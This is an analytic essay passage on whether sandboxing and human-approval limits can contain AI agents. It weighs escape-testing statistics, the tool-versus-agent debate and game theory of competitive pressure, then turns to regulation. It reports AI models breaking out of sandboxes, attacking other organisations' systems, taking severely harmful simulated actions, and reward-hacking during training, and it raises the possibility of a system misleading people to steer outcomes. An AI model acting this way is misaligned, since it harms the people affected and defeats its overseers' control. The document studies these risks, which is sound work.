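The most useful evidence would show whether successive models can escape environments that independent testers have already verified as sealed. If escapes stayed close to zero as the models improved, faulty configuration would be the better explanation for the failures of 2026. More frequent escapes would seriously weaken the case that encapsulation can contain general-purpose agents.

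Some early evidence supports the first reading. Anthropic checked recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox software and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden resources outside. Models had used several misconfigurations, but had not compromised any outside system. But Anthropic did this review itself, and another of its reviews had missed an incident. AISI's agents didn't try to break out of their sandbox either, though they already had internet access and so had little reason to.

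To be 95% confident that agents escape in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without an escape. Runs in which agents can share discoveries aren't independent, because one agent's success can let hundreds of others escape. The testers would also have to publish the number of failed escape attempts.

More capable models are not necessarily more willing to cause harm. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a system whose operator depends on its restraint. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

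Training may explain part of the behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model was prone to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the version without that training and several public models misbehaved less. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause, but if it is a major one, developers could make agents safer without making them less capable, and the pessimistic reading would be too strong.

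METR wants independent investigators to examine each serious incident. According to The Decoder, they would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Anthropic has agreed to such an investigation of its four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

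## Whether competition and law allow limits to hold

A developer spends time and money on a properly sealed test environment before a product goes on sale, but a fixed limit or human check in a working product adds expense or delay every day. A competitor without one can charge less or work faster. Critics of tool AI have long argued that this pressure will eventually undo any limits people agree on.

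### The tool AI debate

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. One charity it considered was the Singularity Institute, which studied how to give a superhuman AI goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had ignored a safer option, building AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out that last step, even in a superhuman system.

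Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software already acts without human approval. A car, for example, changes its fuel mixture without the driver's permission. Programmers involve a person only when the person's advice is worth the effort of getting it, and usually it isn't. Yudkowsky also doubted that advice from a superhuman system would be safe. People might be unable to check a plan that rested on billions of calculations. If its makers rewarded the system for good outcomes, it might give people false information because believing it would lead them to the outcome it scored highest.

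Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that this called for security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents, so his proposal depended on someone being able to enforce it.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen expanded Yudkowsky's remark about cost into a longer argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process. If human review takes a share h of the time, improving everything else can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h.

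Suppose a dosing program takes two minutes to prepare an order and a pharmacist takes two minutes to check it. Removing the pharmacist would halve the time. If engineers cut the program's part to one second, removing her would cut the time from 121 seconds to one. So the faster the program gets, the more a company can gain by removing the person, at least where speed matters. Speed may hardly matter on a hospital ward. If a nurse takes another 30 minutes to bring the drug, the pharmacist's check takes only about 6% of the total time, and the hospital's main reason to remove her would be to save her salary.

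Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, decide how long to work on a problem and use other software. On this argument, an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always choose to only give advice. That is true only if the agent has learned when to hold back, and it leaves out the harm an agent does while learning. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside the program, such as which part of an image to examine. A developer can allow those without giving the program authority over anything outside it.

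Gwern thinks no high-speed trading firm could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable, and so finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising. But an automatic cap on Knight's exposure would have stopped the orders without involving anyone. The economic objection is strong against a rule that AI may only advise, but weaker against encapsulation, which lets a system act within limits. It still has some force against encapsulation, because one general agent with broad access may be cheaper than ten narrow programs. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain.

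### Two firms and one limit

A small example from game theory shows how this pressure works. Two companies, North and South, sell dosing programs that require a pharmacist's approval. Either could remove that limit. These are their invented yearly profits in millions of euros, before any fines or compensation:

| | South keeps the limit | South removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the limit** | North 10, South 10 | North 3, South 14 |
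| **North removes it** | North 14, South 3 | North 6, South 6 |

If South keeps its limit, North can raise its profit from 10 to 14 by removing its own, because hospitals save on staff and switch to North. If South removes its limit, North earns 6 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. North therefore earns more by removing its limit whatever South does, and the same is true for South. Once both have removed their limits, a price war takes away their gains and each earns 6, though both would have preferred to keep the limits and earn 10.

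Fines can change this if they average more than €4 million a year for a company that removes the limit. Keeping the limit is then the better choice whatever the competitor does. If the average is between €3 million and €4 million, one company removes the limit and the other keeps it, because removing it is profitable only if the competitor has not. If inspectors catch one offender in four each year, each fine would have to be more than €16 million to bring the average above €4 million.

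Liability for harm can also give companies a reason to keep a limit. Suppose that removing the limit adds a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that does €500 million of damage. A company that had to pay for all of it would expect to lose €5 million a year, so it would keep the limit. But if each company had only €200 million, it could pay no more than that before going bankrupt. Its expected loss would be €2 million a year, and both companies would remove the limit. A law could require them to insure against the full damage. However, no insurer could pay for an existential catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and protection from that liability for more limited systems, which would also make keeping a limit more profitable.

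The companies might manage without a law if they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps the limit until the other removes it, and then removes its own for good. A company that breaks the arrangement earns 14 once and 6 every year after that, instead of 10 every year. If it values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, it does better to keep the limit when

10/(1 − d) ≥ 14 + 6d/(1 − d),

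which means that d has to be at least one half. This works only if each company can quickly see what the other is doing. A company that expects one winner to take the whole market soon also has little reason to care about later years.

### Evidence of the pressure

In May and June 2026, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about how their organisations used AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% the year before. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps autonomously.

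These figures are shares of respondents, who may not be typical and may not all know what their organisation is doing. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. The survey had 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026, so the rise still looks too large to be chance alone. But a company can scale agents without removing limits, for example by using thousands of them and requiring approval for everything they do.

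The same survey gives some reason to doubt that agents already bring a decisive advantage. Only 37% of respondents said AI had had any effect on operating profit, about the same share as the year before, and roughly 20% said running costs had restricted their use of it. Companies may be adopting agents because they expect gains, or because they fear competitors will get them first. Agents were also still less common than chatbots, which are closer to Karnofsky's tools. About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the business, compared with about 20% for agents.

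Agents seem to be less common where failures could injure people. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents reported scaling them in IT departments and 3% in manufacturing. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because McKinsey calculated both figures over the full sample, which includes many people whose organisations don't manufacture anything.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are under commercial pressure too, and that developers are trying to make AI more agentic because customers want it and "it makes business sense".

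Anthropic is a clearer case of a company giving up a limit. In 2023, it published a policy that set safety requirements for increasingly capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not meet the requirements for the next level in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

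Anthropic's explanation closely matches the example of North and South. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

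A company that wants to continue has a reason to blame its competitors, so this explanation is weaker evidence than the decision. The pledge also concerned how Anthropic built its models, and a hospital that limits its dosing software faces different competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work a few months later, after their agents attacked other organisations. Competition therefore did not prevent every pause, although these were temporary and followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies.

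### Where limits have lasted

Aviation regulators have kept costly limits in place for decades. US rules require at least two pilots on every scheduled airliner, although automation handles much of a normal flight. Some manufacturers and airlines wanted to let one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a study in which it could not show that this would be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty, and airlines are still not allowed to do it.

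Medical devices are another example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, where a doctor normally reviews the result. It has also authorised some that work more independently, including a program in 2018 that screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist interpreting the image. That authorisation covered one disease, one camera and adults not already diagnosed with the disease. Manufacturers usually need the FDA's approval to change such a device significantly, unless the agency has already agreed to a plan for the change.

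Certification changes the choice that North and South face, because a company can't sell its program without approval. Its profit from removing the limit falls from 14 to zero, and a competitor can't take its customers by being less careful. Regulators also don't have to catch offenders afterwards, although they depend on what companies tell them, as Boeing's handling of MCAS showed.

These industries may be unusually favourable cases. Crashes are conspicuous, passengers can refuse to fly, and airlines lose expensive aircraft, so limits might have lasted there to some extent even without regulators. General-purpose AI is also harder to certify, since its maker doesn't sell it for one purpose. A doctor can ask an ordinary chatbot about a dose even if no regulator has assessed it for that.

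A regulator that mainly checks products before their sale could also miss a dosing program that a hospital wrote for itself, and this gap may be growing. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because coding agents could help it build the same thing. Tinkoff and colleagues found this most often in technology and healthcare, though only 47 respondents worked for healthcare organisations. Much of this software may be harmless, such as a tool for planning shifts.

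### Lives that limits could cost

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social effects of AI, argues in the Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that holding AI back would also kill people. More than a million people die in road accidents each year, and he claims, without giving a source, that self-driving vehicles could reduce the toll by 80–90%.

The best evidence for large benefits comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, studied 56.7 million miles of its driving and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers. Most of the researchers work for Waymo. The distance was also too short to learn much about deaths, because American traffic causes about one death per 80 million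 miles, so human drivers would probably have caused less than one over the same distance.

Even so, delay could lead to many deaths. Suppose that self-driving vehicles would prevent 800,000 deaths a year (80% of a million) once everyone used them. A rule that delayed every stage of the changeover by one year would then result in 800,000 more deaths in total. That total is the same however long the changeover takes, and over 30 years it would average about 27,000 deaths a year. The true loss could be far smaller, because about nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which may adopt such vehicles late or never.

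An advocate could justify that delay by the catastrophes it prevents, but only if those catastrophes were very large or fairly likely. For example, avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of 800 million deaths would offset the loss of 800,000 lives. Nobody has shown that robot taxis pose a risk anywhere near that large.

The argument that limits can lead to more deaths is strong against requiring a human driver, but much weaker against encapsulation. Waymo's cars have a single task and operate only in areas the company has prepared for, but they can brake and steer without anyone's approval. They have built their safety record so far under these tight limits. A bad update could still affect the whole fleet, but staged releases would reduce that danger with few additional deaths.

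Kaplan also thinks that good AI is the best protection against malicious AI, for example by helping researchers to develop vaccines or repair software. A defender who takes a day to approve each step could easily lose to an attacker who doesn't wait for approval, as the speed of the Hugging Face attack suggests. A hospital could let a defensive program disconnect a suspicious office computer for an hour without approval, since someone can easily reverse that, but require approval before the program touches the systems that keep patients alive. Some attacks would probably succeed because of that requirement. But CrowdStrike's failure shows that security software with broad authority, installed on millions of computers, can do as much damage as an attack.

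Kaplan mainly argues against a ban on superintelligence. He supports regulating what people may do with AI, so he objects less to limits on deployment than his criticism of "doomers" suggests.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to give this job to someone with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include safety functions in the supply of electricity, so these requirements would apply to a learned controller that protects a power grid, but the Act exempts military systems.

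National authorities enforce these duties. They can order a company to withdraw a system or fine it. For most companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If North and South each had a turnover below €500 million, their maximum would be €15 million. With inspectors catching one offender in four each year, an offender would then pay at most €3.75 million a year on average, which is slightly too little to make both companies keep the limit. The threat of having to withdraw their systems would probably matter more to them.

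None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses such as electricity supply will begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Act also largely exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, which gives companies a reason to launch before then.

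Article 14 mainly limits a system's authority and does not cap how many copies a company may sell. Its requirements could also lead to the kind of oversight Green criticises, which exists only on paper, unless regulators measure how many errors the overseers catch.

The best-known commitment on AI and nuclear weapons is a statement rather than a law. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not rule out AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, and they created no inspections or penalties. The following month, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That policy binds only the United States, and a later Congress could change it.

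Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help officials clear up a false alarm, but it doesn't limit what either country's systems may do.

The lack of enforcement may matter less here than between companies. A government that let software launch its missiles would itself risk an accidental war, so it has a reason to keep people in charge whatever its opponent does. That reason would weaken if leaders came to believe an attack could destroy their weapons before anyone had time to decide whether to launch them.

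The US government has mostly asked AI companies to limit themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". He promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

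The accord asks companies to supervise themselves and does not set limits on tasks, connections, copies or authority. It could still help if the auditors published what they found. Six companies that compete every year might then keep a promise, as North and South could, because each would quickly see if another broke it. But companies outside the accord have promised nothing, and any signatory can leave without a penalty.

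### Who benefits from warnings of catastrophe

Some critics think attention to catastrophe has already distorted policy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many papers made bold predictions or calculated probabilities on weak foundations, and that hardly any discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. They argue that precise-looking numbers give speculation undeserved authority.

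Bareis and colleagues also argue that these stories affect who has power. Public attention is limited, so discussion of a possible AI takeover draws it away from the market power of large technology companies and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. The companies can also benefit, since a warning that their product might end civilisation advertises how powerful it is. As evidence of political influence, they cite a speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction, and a Californian bill, SB 1047, that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft.

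Their criticism of the papers is better supported than their account of politics, which rests on a few examples outside the review. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so fear of catastrophe has not always decided policy. They also collected the papers in September 2024, before AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents make loss of control less speculative, though they are far from an existential catastrophe.

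The criticism applies most directly to premise 4. An advocate of encapsulation can reply that limits on deployment also prevent harm now. A pharmacist who can reject a dose protects patients whether or not AI will threaten humanity, and stronger limits on MCAS might have saved 346 people. Bareis and colleagues describe a small group of papers that start from what needs protecting, such as life and personal security, instead of from how intelligent a system is. One of these papers, by Bajgar and Horenovsky, would cover autonomous vehicles and other systems already in use. Encapsulation fits that approach well, because limiting what a program may do in a hospital doesn't require settling what AGI is.

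This reply does not address the worry about corporate power. A single company could supply tightly limited programs to every hospital in a country and still dictate their price. Certification may strengthen such a company, because a large firm can spread the cost of approval over more sales than a small one can. Regulators could reduce that advantage by charging small firms less or paying for some of the tests.
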